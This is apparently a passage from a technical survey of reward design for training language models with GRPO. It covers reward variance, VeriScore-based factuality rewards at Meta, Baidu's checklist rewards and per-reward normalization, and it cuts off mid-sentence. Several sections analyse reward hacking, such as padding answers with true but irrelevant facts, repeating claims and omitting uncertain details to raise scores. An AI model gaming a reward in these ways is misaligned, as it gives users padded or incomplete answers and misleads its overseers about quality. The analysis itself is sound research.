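Later work has found failures that low variance doesn't explain. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its quality collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so slow learning doesn't explain the collapse.

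Shang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the variance theorems, argue that it matters which answers a reward model scores wrongly, beyond how those errors affect variance. In one experiment, they added two formatting rules to each prompt and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using either a partial-credit reward of 0.5 for each rule followed or an all-or-nothing reward of 1 for following both. When the starting policy followed one rule much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier rule with partial credit but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward.

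Variance alone would favor partial credit. If a policy follows the easy rule half of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently, partial credit has a variance of about 0.067 and the all-or-nothing reward about 0.010. GRPO evens out that difference in size, so the experiment tests which answers the reward favors. The result also isn't universal, since in some cases the policy learned both rules quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

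Completeness rewards usually give partial credit too, but Shang and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect that this causes less trouble. A mediocre answer delays learning most when it has little in common with the best answer, and may not delay it at all when the two are similar. An answer that names two of three gases shares most of its content with the full answer, so learning to write it should also make the full answer more likely.

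### Ways to raise the variance

Multiplying all rewards by a constant raises their variance but adds no information. When the true gradient is tiny, the estimate from a few sampled answers may be mostly noise, and multiplication amplifies the noise along with the signal. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards didn't change their results. They suggest training reward models to leave wider gaps between good and bad answers, but did not test this.

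Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, change the gaps between scores after the reward model has run. Their method maximizes the scores' variance while keeping the average the same, keeping every score within a fixed range and never reversing the original order. They report significantly more efficient training than with ordinary GRPO.

The method, applied to the narrow model's four scores with a range of 0 to 1, would give 0 to A, 0.06 to B, and 1 to both C and D. The variance would rise from 0.000125 to about 0.24. But the gap between B and C would grow from 0.01 to 0.94, while the gap between C and D, also 0.01 originally, would disappear. If the original gaps were only noise, training would now push the policy strongly in an arbitrary direction.

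GRPO's division by the standard deviation carries a similar risk. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's estimate is inversely proportional to reward variance, other things being equal. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is more favorable, and describes the division as a sensible adjustment of the step size for each prompt. On mathematics problems, the division improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no statistically significant difference at 7 billion parameters.

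Changing the policy can work better than changing the scores. The 2023 paper on vanishing gradients found that higher learning rates and more random sampling were inadequate, but that fine-tuning on example answers before reinforcement learning greatly reduced the number of prompts whose scores had almost no spread. On some datasets, fine-tuning on examples for 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved with examples for all of them. Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers before using their three reward models, which may have given those models more differences to score.

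## Factual precision, detail and relevance as one training reward at Meta

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Meta that trained a policy with 8 billion parameters, about ten times the size of T5-large. The reward is the sum of scores for factual precision, amount of correct detail and relevance.

Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but a GPT-4o judge then tended to prefer the original model's answers. Adding a relevance reward reversed that preference and lowered precision by less than two points. The detail reward proved optional, and the team's main model was trained without it.

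The project began with a problem in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. On six benchmarks of long factual answers, evidence supported 55.0% of the claims made by DeepSeek-V3 but only 44.7% of those made by DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. The Meta team suspected that reinforcement learning for such models focuses on mathematics and code and neglects factual accuracy.

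### How VeriScore checks an answer

Wu and colleagues' factuality model compared each sentence with passages supplied in the prompt. Open-ended questions come without passages, so the Meta reward uses VeriScore, a procedure from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) that searches for evidence. It has three steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and extracts the verifiable claims. Each claim describes one event or state, with the dates, places and other details needed to identify it. The model also sees the neighboring sentences, so it can replace "he" with a name. It skips opinions, advice and fiction.
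2. Each claim becomes a Google query, and the program keeps the title, snippet and link of up to 10 results.
3. A second model labels the claim "supported" if the results support every part of it, and "unsupported" otherwise.

As with Wu and colleagues' labels, an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. When annotators checked 320 claims by hand, the search results supported 55% of them, contradicted fewer than 3% and were inconclusive for the rest. Claims that connect two facts are especially hard to confirm. Search results may show that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that he is a famous martial artist, but not that the win solidified his reputation. Training on VeriScore could therefore push a policy toward simple, encyclopedic statements and away from explanations, even correct ones.

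### From two minutes to five seconds

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) explain in *VeriFastScore* why the original program is slow. An average answer in their data has 14 sentences and 23 claims, so the program makes 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verification model. This takes about 100 seconds, roughly 80% of it spent on the language models.

The Meta team reported that the original took two minutes per answer, and cut this to under five seconds by running the calls in parallel. All the sentences go to the extraction model in one batch, all the searches run at once, and all the claims go to the verification model in another batch. The total amount of work is the same, so the speedup comes from hardware. The verification service ran on 32 H100 GPUs, the same number the team used to update the policy.

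Reinforcement learning used about 4,000 questions with four answers each. Scoring those 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 days at two minutes each, or 22 hours at five seconds.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all the claims in a single pass. It was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. But it missed 15% of the claims that VeriScore found and labeled another 18% differently. They also still considered it less suited to RLHF because of the delay.

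### The reward formula

For an answer in the correct format, the reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control the detail and relevance rewards. An answer that doesn't separate its reasoning from its final text in the required way gets a reward of −1. VeriScore checks only the final text, so a false statement in the reasoning isn't penalized unless it also appears there.

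The detail reward differs from a completeness reward because F counts every supported claim, whether or not the question calls for it. An answer that leaves out argon could get the same detail reward by including an extra fact about oxygen. The checklist rewards in the next section are designed to prevent this.

The table compares two equally relevant answers, so it leaves out the relevance reward. The logarithm is natural.

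| | Supported claims | All claims | F / (T + 1) | log(1 + F) | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 30 | 40 | 0.732 | 3.434 | 0.766 | 1.075 |
| Second answer | 44 | 61 | 0.710 | 3.807 | 0.748 | 1.090 |

The second answer has 14 more supported claims but also 7 more unsupported ones, so it scores 0.022 lower on precision. Its detail bonus is 0.004 higher when λ is 0.01, which leaves its total reward below the first answer's, and 0.037 higher when λ is 0.1, which puts it above. The two rewards are equal when λ is about 0.06.

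Under the same formula, if λ is zero, an extra claim raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being supported is greater than F / (T + 1). For the first answer, that threshold is 73%. A λ of 0.01 lowers it to 72%, and a λ of 0.1 lowers it to 65%, so the policy gains from including facts it is less sure of.

An answer receives the full relevance reward if it beats the reference answer and none otherwise. With μ at 0.1, beating the reference adds about as much reward as turning 4 of the first answer's 10 unsupported claims into supported ones. If all four answers to a question beat the reference, the relevance reward has no effect on that update. It therefore helps keep the policy from becoming worse than the original model but does little to make it much better.

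### Training and results

The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is small and old by 2026 standards. Llama 4, a larger model, generated 7,000 training questions, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. Its examples came from real chatbot conversations and from non-test questions in LongFact, one of the six benchmarks.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning. The original model wrote 10 answers with reasoning to each of 3,000 questions, and the Meta team trained it on the answer with the highest precision. From there, they compared two methods on the other 4,000 questions:

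- **DPO** used 3,700 pairs of answers. Each pair had the largest available gap in precision, more than 10 points, between two answers of similar length.
- **GRPO** used the reward above, with four new answers to each question. The team chose a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

In the results, precision is F / T and detail is the number of supported claims. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

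| Model | Precision | Detail | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and GRPO reached almost the same precision, but GRPO's win rate was 16.6 points higher. This isn't a fair comparison of the two algorithms, because the team chose the DPO pairs for precision while the GRPO reward included relevance. With a reward for precision alone, GRPO's win rate was 43.5%. About a third of the gap remains when both methods target precision, and the relevance reward accounts for the rest.

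The win rate also varied by benchmark. The GRPO model won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact, whose questions had served as examples for the training set, but only 47.1% on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions. However, its precision on Factory-Hard rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, the largest gain on any of the six benchmarks.

### What each reward contributed

The Meta team repeated GRPO with different combinations of the three rewards.

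| Rewards | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
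| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The policy trained on precision and detail had the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The team found that its answers contained correct but general statements that were less relevant to the question. Adding relevance, rather than detail, to the precision reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by 1.6 points.

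The paper presents a reward with three components, but its main model was trained only on precision and relevance. The headline results, including the 23% increase in detail, therefore come from a policy that was never rewarded for detail. The team reports that its main conclusions also hold with λ at 0.01. That version made 40% more supported claims than the original model, but its win rate of 51.8% is too close to 50% to show that GPT-4o preferred it. If the six benchmarks have about 1,800 questions in total, the margin of error on an average win rate is between 2 and 3 points.

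That margin covers only the choice of questions, not chance variation in a single training run, which may explain some of the difference between the two runs. When λ is 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds just 0.0024 to the reward through the detail bonus, while the accompanying rise in precision adds about 0.048, or 20 times as much. The policy trained on precision alone could therefore have collected most of that extra reward by behaving in the same way, but it didn't learn to.

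The ablation also has no run with the relevance judge as the only reward. It shows that precision must be paired with a second reward, but not whether the combination works better than a single judgment of overall quality.

### Why precision training added detail

Training for precision usually shortens answers, because leaving out doubtful claims is an easy way to avoid errors. Detail fell from 23.5 to 17.5 supported claims in the supervised stage, which fits this pattern. The Meta team writes that optimizing for factuality alone makes answers much shorter and less detailed, but in its ablation, GRPO with only the precision reward raised detail to 30.0 supported claims.

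The threshold for adding a claim suggests an explanation. The supervised model's precision was about 56%, so adding any fact with a better than 56% chance of being supported would raise its expected reward. A model that has made only 17 supported claims about a topic can probably produce more such facts. As precision improves, the threshold rises and fewer facts are worth adding. The "+ 1" in the formula, included to avoid division by zero, also discourages very short answers, because a single supported claim scores 0.5 while 50 out of 50 score 0.98.

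The total number of claims still fell slightly, from 45.6 in the original model to 40.1. The policy removed more than half of the unsupported claims and replaced some of them with supported ones. An earlier method, *FactAlign* (2024), also produced longer answers, but it selected training answers by F1@100, which directly rewards length by giving full marks for recall only to answers with at least 100 supported facts. The main effect was more text, with precision about the same.

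### True but irrelevant facts

A policy can score well on precision and detail by adding correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the Meta team asked a policy who Leon Wildes is. Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The policy wrote that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore rated the answer as both precise and detailed.

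Suppose the policy can make only five claims about Wildes, two of them supported. The precision term is 2/6, or 0.33. If it adds 30 claims about immigration law and 28 are supported, the term rises to 30/36, or 0.83. The precision reward alone encourages this kind of reward hacking.

A relevance reward of 0.1 wouldn't outweigh that gain of 0.5. It works better on ordinary questions, where the policy already makes many claims. Adding 10 irrelevant but supported claims to the answer with 30 of 40 claims supported raises its precision term by only 0.05, so losing the relevance reward would lower the total reward. The risk should be greatest for obscure topics, and a single value of μ can't suit both cases.

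*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) offers some independent evidence that changing the subject improves precision. Precision was two to three points higher when the model wrote about two topics, such as a person's early life and career, than when it wrote at length about one. The paper concludes that long answers become less accurate because the model runs out of facts it knows reliably.

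Repetition is another form of padding. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, and proposes counting only claims that are unique and informative. That would catch repetition but not the facts about immigration law, which are unique and informative and could be excluded only by checking them against the question.

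### What the relevance judge measures

The relevance reward comes from a broad judgment by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that training started from. The judge writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether that answer or the policy's follows the instructions better and has higher quality. The prompt includes instructions not to verify facts or let length influence the decision, but it has no question specifically about relevance.

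In effect, the relevance reward is an overall reward with factuality left out, since an answer can lose for being off topic, incomplete, badly organized or hard to read. The ablation therefore supports pairing a factuality reward with a general quality reward, but it doesn't show that relevance deserves its own score. The win rate used for evaluation also measures general preference, so it can't show whether relevance or something else improved.

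A judge that compares its own answer with another may favor its own. If this bias is strong, many groups could have no winning answer, and the relevance reward would then have no effect. The Meta team found that the small judge worked reasonably well and did not test a stronger one.

### Automatic judges and no human check

During training, the Meta team used Llama-3.3-70B to extract and verify claims. For evaluation, it used the original VeriScore, which does this with its own smaller models, and replaced Llama with GPT-4o as the judge of quality. The gains therefore don't depend on the quirks of one model. But the training and evaluation versions of VeriScore define claims in the same way and rely on Google results, so a policy that learned to exploit those features would score well on both.

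The paper's sample answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show improvement but also possible padding. The original model's answer included a made-up founder and founding date, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model's answer left out the founder and correctly dated the hospital to 1736. But it gave both the date and the address twice, and each repetition could count as an extra supported claim.

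No people checked the results. The team says verifying one long answer by hand costs about $4, which it considers prohibitive for the full evaluation. Checking 200 answers from each of two models would cost about $1,600 and could show how many of the "unsupported" claims were false and whether readers found the added facts useful.

### The same reward on other models

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, used Meta's reward as a baseline for their own method and got much smaller gains in precision with it. They trained five models and evaluated them on five of the same benchmarks, using GPT-5 to run VeriScore. They measured recall as the number of supported claims divided by a typical number for the benchmark, capped at 100%.

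| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 79.9% | 81.1% |

The two Llama models produced more supported facts without becoming more precise, and the smaller Qwen models barely changed. These results don't directly contradict Meta's, because the evaluation differs and Luo and colleagues used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. Luo and colleagues also don't state the values of λ and μ. A high λ would explain the Llama results, since it rewards the policy for adding facts it is less likely to get right.

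Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had more success with precision in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. In their tests, a VeriScore reward cut Qwen3-8B's share of incorrect claims from 76.2% to 51.7%. But it also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, by 22.8%, so they favored an all-or-nothing factuality reward.

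## Completeness measured against a checklist of verified facts

A program can't score completeness without a list of what the answer should contain, and open-ended questions rarely come with one. Explanations of motor-racing strategy are an exception because the race data includes the pit stops and results that matter, so *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) measures their recall directly.

Wu and colleagues trained their completeness model on rankings derived from human-corrected answers. Later work uses three automatic substitutes: the number of supported facts, that number divided by a fixed target, and the share of a question-specific checklist that the answer covers.

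### Counting facts and checking a list

Suppose there are two answers to the earlier question about the three most common gases in the atmosphere, and the dataset's fixed target is four facts.

| Answer | Supported facts | Divided by 4 | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names all three gases | 3 | 75% | 3 of 3 |
| Names nitrogen and oxygen, then adds four true facts about oxygen | 6 | 150% | 2 of 3 |

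The count is higher for the second answer because that answer is longer. Meta's formula also bases its detail reward on this count. Dividing by four doesn't change the order. Song and colleagues cap the ratio at 100%, which removes the impossible value but still ranks the answer without argon first.

A count can also reward changing the subject, as in the answer about Leon Wildes. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Meta's method with about a tenth of the original training. Even with the relevance reward included, the total reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies.

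Another problem with the fixed target is that it depends on which models are being compared, because Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in those models' answers. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with several targets, using the harmonic mean of precision and the capped ratio. One model's score fell from 0.442 with a target of 5 claims to 0.331 with a target of 29. The low target came from a group of twelve models that included five versions of a model that wrote one-sentence answers. The drop of 0.111 was more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the models that wrote full answers.

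A checklist avoids both problems. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) traces the idea to 2003, when Voorhees proposed lists of "nuggets", small useful facts that assessors labeled vital or okay. Deciding whether an answer covers a listed fact can be difficult because, as *LongRecall* (2025) notes, several statements may together imply a fact that none of them states alone.

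The list also has to come from somewhere. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, retrieve documents about the question, have a language model extract the facts, and rate each fact for relevance and importance. Their weighted recall is

weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all listed facts

so omitting a central fact costs more than omitting a minor one. With all facts weighted equally, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct covered only 5.0% of the listed facts in biographies. But its precision was also just 8.0%, whereas Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% for the same model with web searches and 14.0% with Wikipedia articles on a larger set of biographies. The retrieved documents were probably too narrow to judge the answers fairly, which would distort a checklist built from them too.

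### How Baidu builds its checklists

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, describe a checklist reward developed at Baidu, the Chinese technology company. Their method, KLCF, is meant to make a policy state more of what its base model already knows without making things up. A base model is a language model before any training to follow instructions. KLCF builds a checklist for each training question in four steps:

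1. The base model sees ten example questions with answers, then writes eight answers to the training question. A high sampling temperature makes them more varied.
2. A claim extraction model breaks the answers into single verifiable claims and pools them.
3. A program retrieves ten Wikipedia documents for each claim, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labels the claim as supported, refuted or undecided.
4. A filter discards duplicates and less important facts from the supported claims. What remains is the checklist.

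For Qwen2.5-14B, the main model in the experiments, the average question had about 38 supported claims, of which 11 reached the checklist.

Claims about anything missing from a checklist can't be checked against it, so Li and colleagues also trained a truthfulness model. They fine-tuned the base model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate, without looking anything up, the probability that a claim is true. It was 83.5% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. They left the undecided claims, about 17% of the total, out of its training data, so its scores for such claims are extrapolations.

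### The three factual rewards

During training, another model compares the answer with the checklist and labels each item consistent, contradictory or missing. If C, X and M are the numbers of items with those labels, the rewards are

checklist recall = C / (C + X + M)

checklist precision = C / (C + X)

truthfulness = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of claims in the answer, and each s is the truthfulness model's score, between 0 and 1, for one claim. Checklist precision is 0 if the answer addresses none of the items.

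Suppose the question is who Marie Curie was, and the checklist has five facts: she was born in Warsaw, discovered radium with Pierre Curie, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, and died in 1934. The answer being checked is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She and her husband discovered radium. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905. She had two daughters."

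Two items are consistent, one is contradictory and two are missing, so recall is 2/5 and precision is 2/3. If the truthfulness model gives each true claim 0.9 and the wrong date 0.3, truthfulness is 3.0/4, or 0.75. The table shows how changes to the answer affect the rewards. The total uses Li and colleagues' weights of ¼ for recall, ¼ for precision and ½ for truthfulness.

| Change | Recall | Precision | Truthfulness | Total |
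|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Add the 1911 prize | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Add a true fact that isn't on the checklist | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Delete the claim about 1905 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Correct 1905 to 1903 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Mentioning the 1911 prize adds almost six times as much reward as mentioning a true fact that isn't on the checklist, so padding adds little. Deleting the wrong claim adds about three-quarters as much reward as correcting it. The reward therefore encourages leaving out any date the policy is uncertain about.

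### What each reward contributed

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO under six sets of weights. LongWiki is a benchmark of questions based on Wikipedia articles.

| Recall weight | Precision weight | Truthfulness weight | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | – | – |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
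| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.512 | 95.4% | 70.3% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

The recall column is the number of supported facts divided by 32 and capped at 1, rather than checklist recall. The evaluation therefore uses a fixed target, although the training doesn't. GPT-4.1 determined the win rates by comparing each trained model's answers with the base model's.

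Training on truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but cut recall almost in half, and GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's only 15.3% of the time on Factory. Adding a reward for checklist precision helped a little, but recall recovered only in the runs that rewarded it directly.

On LongWiki, the chosen mixture raised precision by 11.7 points and recall by 2 points over the base model. On LongFact, the larger gain was in recall, which rose from 0.614 to 0.776, while precision rose by 1.9 points.

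The checklist rewards alone barely changed the LongWiki scores, but they produced the highest win rate on Factory. Precision on Factory was 0.266, below the base model's 0.302 or 0.314 (the paper gives both figures), so GPT-4.1 evidently rated fuller answers higher even when they were less accurate. The 95% win rate is also less impressive because the base model was never trained to follow instructions and is easy to beat.

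### Training on FActScore alone

FActScore is an older measure of factual precision that splits an answer into small facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. Li and colleagues used it as a reward to train both the base model and a distilled model, which another developer had fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1. They also tried combining FActScore with a reward for the number of claims.

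| Starting model | Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | FActScore | 0.532 | 0.473 | 54.7% | 35.9% |
| Base | KLCF | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Distilled | FActScore | 0.472 | 0.647 | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| Distilled | FActScore and number of claims | 0.616 | 0.568 | 70.3% | 61.5% |
| Distilled | KLCF | 0.663 | 0.597 | 79.3% | 66.5% |

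Training the distilled model with FActScore as the only reward raised precision more than KLCF did, but lowered recall from 0.503 to 0.472. KLCF raised both precision and recall. The comparison that starts from the base model is less convincing because the FActScore run may have been poorly tuned. That run reached a FActScore of only 54.8%, while training on truthfulness alone reached 69.6% without using FActScore as a reward.

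The run that also rewarded the number of claims is the most useful comparison for completeness. It closed about three-quarters of the gap in recall between FActScore alone and KLCF. The 5-point difference in Factory win rates could easily be chance with 250 questions, though the 9-point difference on LongFact probably isn't. These tests don't measure whether answers contain the right facts, which is the main advantage expected of a checklist, because recall here counts any supported fact and the win rates reflect a broad judgment of quality.

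KLCF is also faster to run. Computing its rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. The rest of each step took 85 seconds with either method, so a whole step was 5.4 times as fast with KLCF. Building the checklists and training the reward models took about 20 hours beforehand, but the faster steps make up that time after about 78 steps, and one pass through the training questions takes just over 200.

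### Facts the base model never mentions

A KLCF checklist contains only facts that the base model stated in at least one of its eight answers. If none of them mentions argon, argon can't be on the list, and an answer that omits it can still get full marks. The reward therefore measures completeness relative to what the base model knows and tends to say. A fact that appears in 30% of the model's answers has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one of eight, but a fact that appears in 10% has only a 57% chance. The filter or a gap in Wikipedia can still keep a fact that does appear off the checklist.

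Li and colleagues describe this limit as deliberate, since they want the model's answers to include what it has already learned. But the limit conflicts with their suggestion that the checklists can be reused for models of other sizes. A checklist made from a 7-billion-parameter model's answers could omit much of what a 32-billion-parameter model has learned, and they built separate checklists for each of their three model sizes.

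### The general-quality and length rewards

Every run in the ablation also included a penalty for incorrect formatting, a penalty for long answers, and a general-quality reward from a small model of human preferences, with a weight of 0.1. During the main run, the general-quality reward rose from 0.1 to 0.8, while checklist recall rose from about 0.4 to 0.75. If these values are unweighted, general quality added 0.07 to the total reward and recall added 0.09. If the general-quality figures already include the weight, general quality added 0.7, about four times the combined gain from the three factual rewards.

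No run in the ablation isolates this influence, but another experiment is somewhat reassuring. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, without the general-quality reward. Its LongFact recall still rose from 0.412 to 0.686, and its precision rose from 0.788 to 0.808.

The length penalty is zero up to 850 tokens and then rises steadily to 1 at 2,048 tokens. With 11 facts on the checklist, covering one more adds about 0.023 to the reward through recall, and an extra 27 tokens beyond the 850-token limit would cancel that gain. Responses settled at about 700 tokens, so the penalty was rarely active, but it may have stopped the recall reward from producing much longer answers.

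### Checklists written by other models

A checklist can come from models other than the one being trained. In *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a checklist for every question, using a reference document where there was one. A third model merged the two into a rubric of up to 25 required and optional points. The rubric can include facts that the model being trained doesn't know, but that model may not be able to supply them truthfully.

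An answer's coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points it covers. Optional points count only if the answer covers every required point, and they can add at most 0.2. If there are four required and two optional points, an answer that covers three required points and both optional ones scores 0.6. An answer that covers all four required points and one optional point scores 0.9.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with five different rewards. Grounding is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer has support and 0 otherwise. Preference is 1 if a judge, told not to focus on factuality, prefers the answer to one from the original model.

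| Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Grounding | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Grounding, number of supported sentences, preference | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Grounding, coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| Grounding, coverage, preference | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |
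| Coverage | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |

The last column is the win rate against a fixed baseline on creative writing prompts. As in Baidu's results, rewarding only grounding makes answers less detailed, and rewarding only coverage makes them longer and more likely to contain unsupported claims. Adding the preference reward to the grounding and coverage rewards mainly improved creative writing.

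The third reward in the table, adapted from Meta's, resulted in lower average coverage than the original model's, but only because of one of the four benchmarks, biographies written without any reference text. Coverage there fell from about 39% to below 5% under every reward. On the other three benchmarks, coverage averaged 48% for the original model, 55% with the Meta-style reward and 65% with the three-part reward for grounding, coverage and preference. Counting supported sentences therefore improved coverage on these three, though the checklist improved it more. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Meta-style reward gave grounding ten times the weight of the count, while the three-part reward weighted grounding and coverage almost equally.

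The policy trained on coverage alone also scored low on grounding partly because its answers were long, and one unsupported sentence reduces an answer's score to zero. On FACTS Grounding, a benchmark in which the model answers from a supplied document, the original model's answers averaged 9.5 factual sentences, and 44% of the answers were fully supported. If errors were independent, about 92% of its sentences would be supported, and at that rate only about 9% of 28-sentence answers would be free of errors. The policy trained on coverage alone wrote answers of that length, and 25% of them were fully supported, so its individual sentences may have been no less reliable than the original model's.

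Longer answers can still contain more errors in total. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on incomplete rubrics made answers much longer, with more factual claims and more incorrect ones. Scores rose with length on criteria that require something to be present, but not on criteria that require something to be absent. A more accurate judge can't fix this if the rubric has no penalty for false or unnecessary material.

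## What happens when scores of different scale are added together

Baidu's three factual rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so none can dominate the sum just because of its scale. But a raw completeness score can be −8 or +8, and when it is added to a factuality score between 0 and 1, it almost entirely determines the total. *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization; Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy developed at NVIDIA, which is to normalize each reward separately before adding them.

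In most tests, GDPO does slightly better than adding the rewards before normalizing them. But it can also inflate noise, and two conflicting rewards can nearly cancel each other out. NVIDIA's experiments cover tool calling, mathematics and code, so applying their results to factuality and completeness in long answers is an inference.

### When one score sets the order

Suppose a policy writes four answers to one question, and the more complete answers are less factual.

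| Answer | Factuality | Completeness | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −8 | −7.1 | −1.26 |
| B | 0.8 | −4 | −3.2 | −0.64 |
| C | 0.7 | 4 | 4.7 | +0.64 |
| D | 0.6 | 8 | 8.6 | +1.26 |

The completeness scores have a variance of 40 and the factuality scores 0.0125, a ratio of 3,200 to 1, so factuality has almost no effect on the sum. Training on completeness alone would give almost the same advantages, ±1.26 and ±0.63. Answer D is reinforced most strongly, although it is the least factual.

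GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't correct the difference in scale, because it comes after the addition and divides both rewards by the same number. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already reported that GRPO gives more weight to whichever reward has the higher variance, which can lead to reward hacking, and proposed normalizing each reward before adding them. Its tests included machine translation and instruction following.

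### Two groups that GRPO can't tell apart

Adding rewards before normalizing them causes a problem even when they all have the same scale. Liu and colleagues consider groups of two answers, scored with two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In one group, the first answer gets neither reward and the second gets one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the second answer gets both rewards, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages because it divides the larger gap by a proportionally larger standard deviation.

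| Group totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, as the paper does. The population standard deviation, used for the four answers above, would give ±1 for GRPO in both rows.

GDPO calculates the advantage in three steps. For each reward k, it first computes

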